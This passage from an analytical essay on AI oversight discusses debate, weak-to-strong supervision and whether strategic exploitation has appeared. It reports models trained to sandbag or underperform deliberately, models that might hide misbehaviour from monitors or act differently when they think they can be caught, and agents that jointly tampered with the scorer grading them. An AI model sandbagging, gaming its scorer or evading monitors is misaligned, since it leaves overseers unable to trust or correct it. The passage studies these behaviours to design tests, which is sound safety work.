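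The newer models that Jang and colleagues trained to hold back are a harder test because they reason before answering and underperform strategically. Reinforcement learning failed to recover their ability, but training on good examples still recovered it quickly. In both studies, the most effective method needed something that an overseer of a superhuman model might not have.

### What would count against the explanation

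Someone who holds the rival explanation can dismiss any good result by saying that the model wasn't really trying to defeat oversight. METR's June report illustrates the difficulty. METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

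This reasoning is sensible, but it can treat both an increase and a decrease in misbehaviour as bad news. METR addresses this problem by asking for different evidence. It argues that an ordinary pre-release test can't show whether training has taught a model to hide from its monitors, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

The modest version of the explanation is easier to test, because researchers can supply the missing motive and opportunity themselves. The following observations would count against it:

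- Researchers train debaters of several sizes against the same weak, frozen judge for equally long, and the larger ones make the judge more accurate.
- Debaters that have learned a lasting goal of misleading the judge, and that demonstrably pursue it outside debates, do no more harm to the verdicts as they become stronger.
- Critics keep exposing planted errors that they can recognise, even when exposing them works against a goal that researchers have trained into the critic.
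- A model behaves the same whether or not it believes that the overseer can catch it.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to carry out the last of these tests by finetuning a model on synthetic documents that support a claim, so that the model comes to believe it. In the test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the model answers harmless questions about data analysis, which a note falsely presents as part of an evaluation of dangerous capabilities. A model that doubts the note has no reason to hold back. Finetuning then strengthens the model's belief in the note, and a drop in its score would suggest that it sandbags when it thinks the stakes are real.

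Researchers could adapt this to debate by convincing some copies of a debater that the judge verifies every claim and others that it verifies none. All the copies would have about the same ability, so a difference in the judge's accuracy would probably come from the copies' beliefs. If there were no difference, the researchers would still have to confirm that the documents had changed those beliefs.

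A model could in principle recognise all of these tests and behave well until they ended, and no experiment on its outputs alone can rule that out. But someone who explains away every successful test this way is no longer predicting anything about the curves.

### Whether exploitation has "not appeared yet"

The claim was already out of date for learned exploitation in 2022, when Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation of reward models. Kenton and colleagues' proposer is a more recent counterexample.

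Strategic exploitation requires a model to reason about the oversight and act to defeat it. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training when they have enough information about their situation. These models could make such plans but mostly lacked the tendency to act on them. The agents in the July incident did act, and their joint work on the scorer fits the definition of strategic exploitation. As of late 2026, therefore, strategic exploitation has appeared, at least where agents can act on the system that scores them.

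The claim still holds in a narrower form. None of the debate or weak-to-strong experiments described here found a model deliberately misleading its judge or supervisor for a goal of its own, or debaters colluding, but few were designed to look for either. The debaters that produced the rising curves date from 2023 and 2024, before models showed as much awareness of being evaluated as they do now, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how current models would debate.
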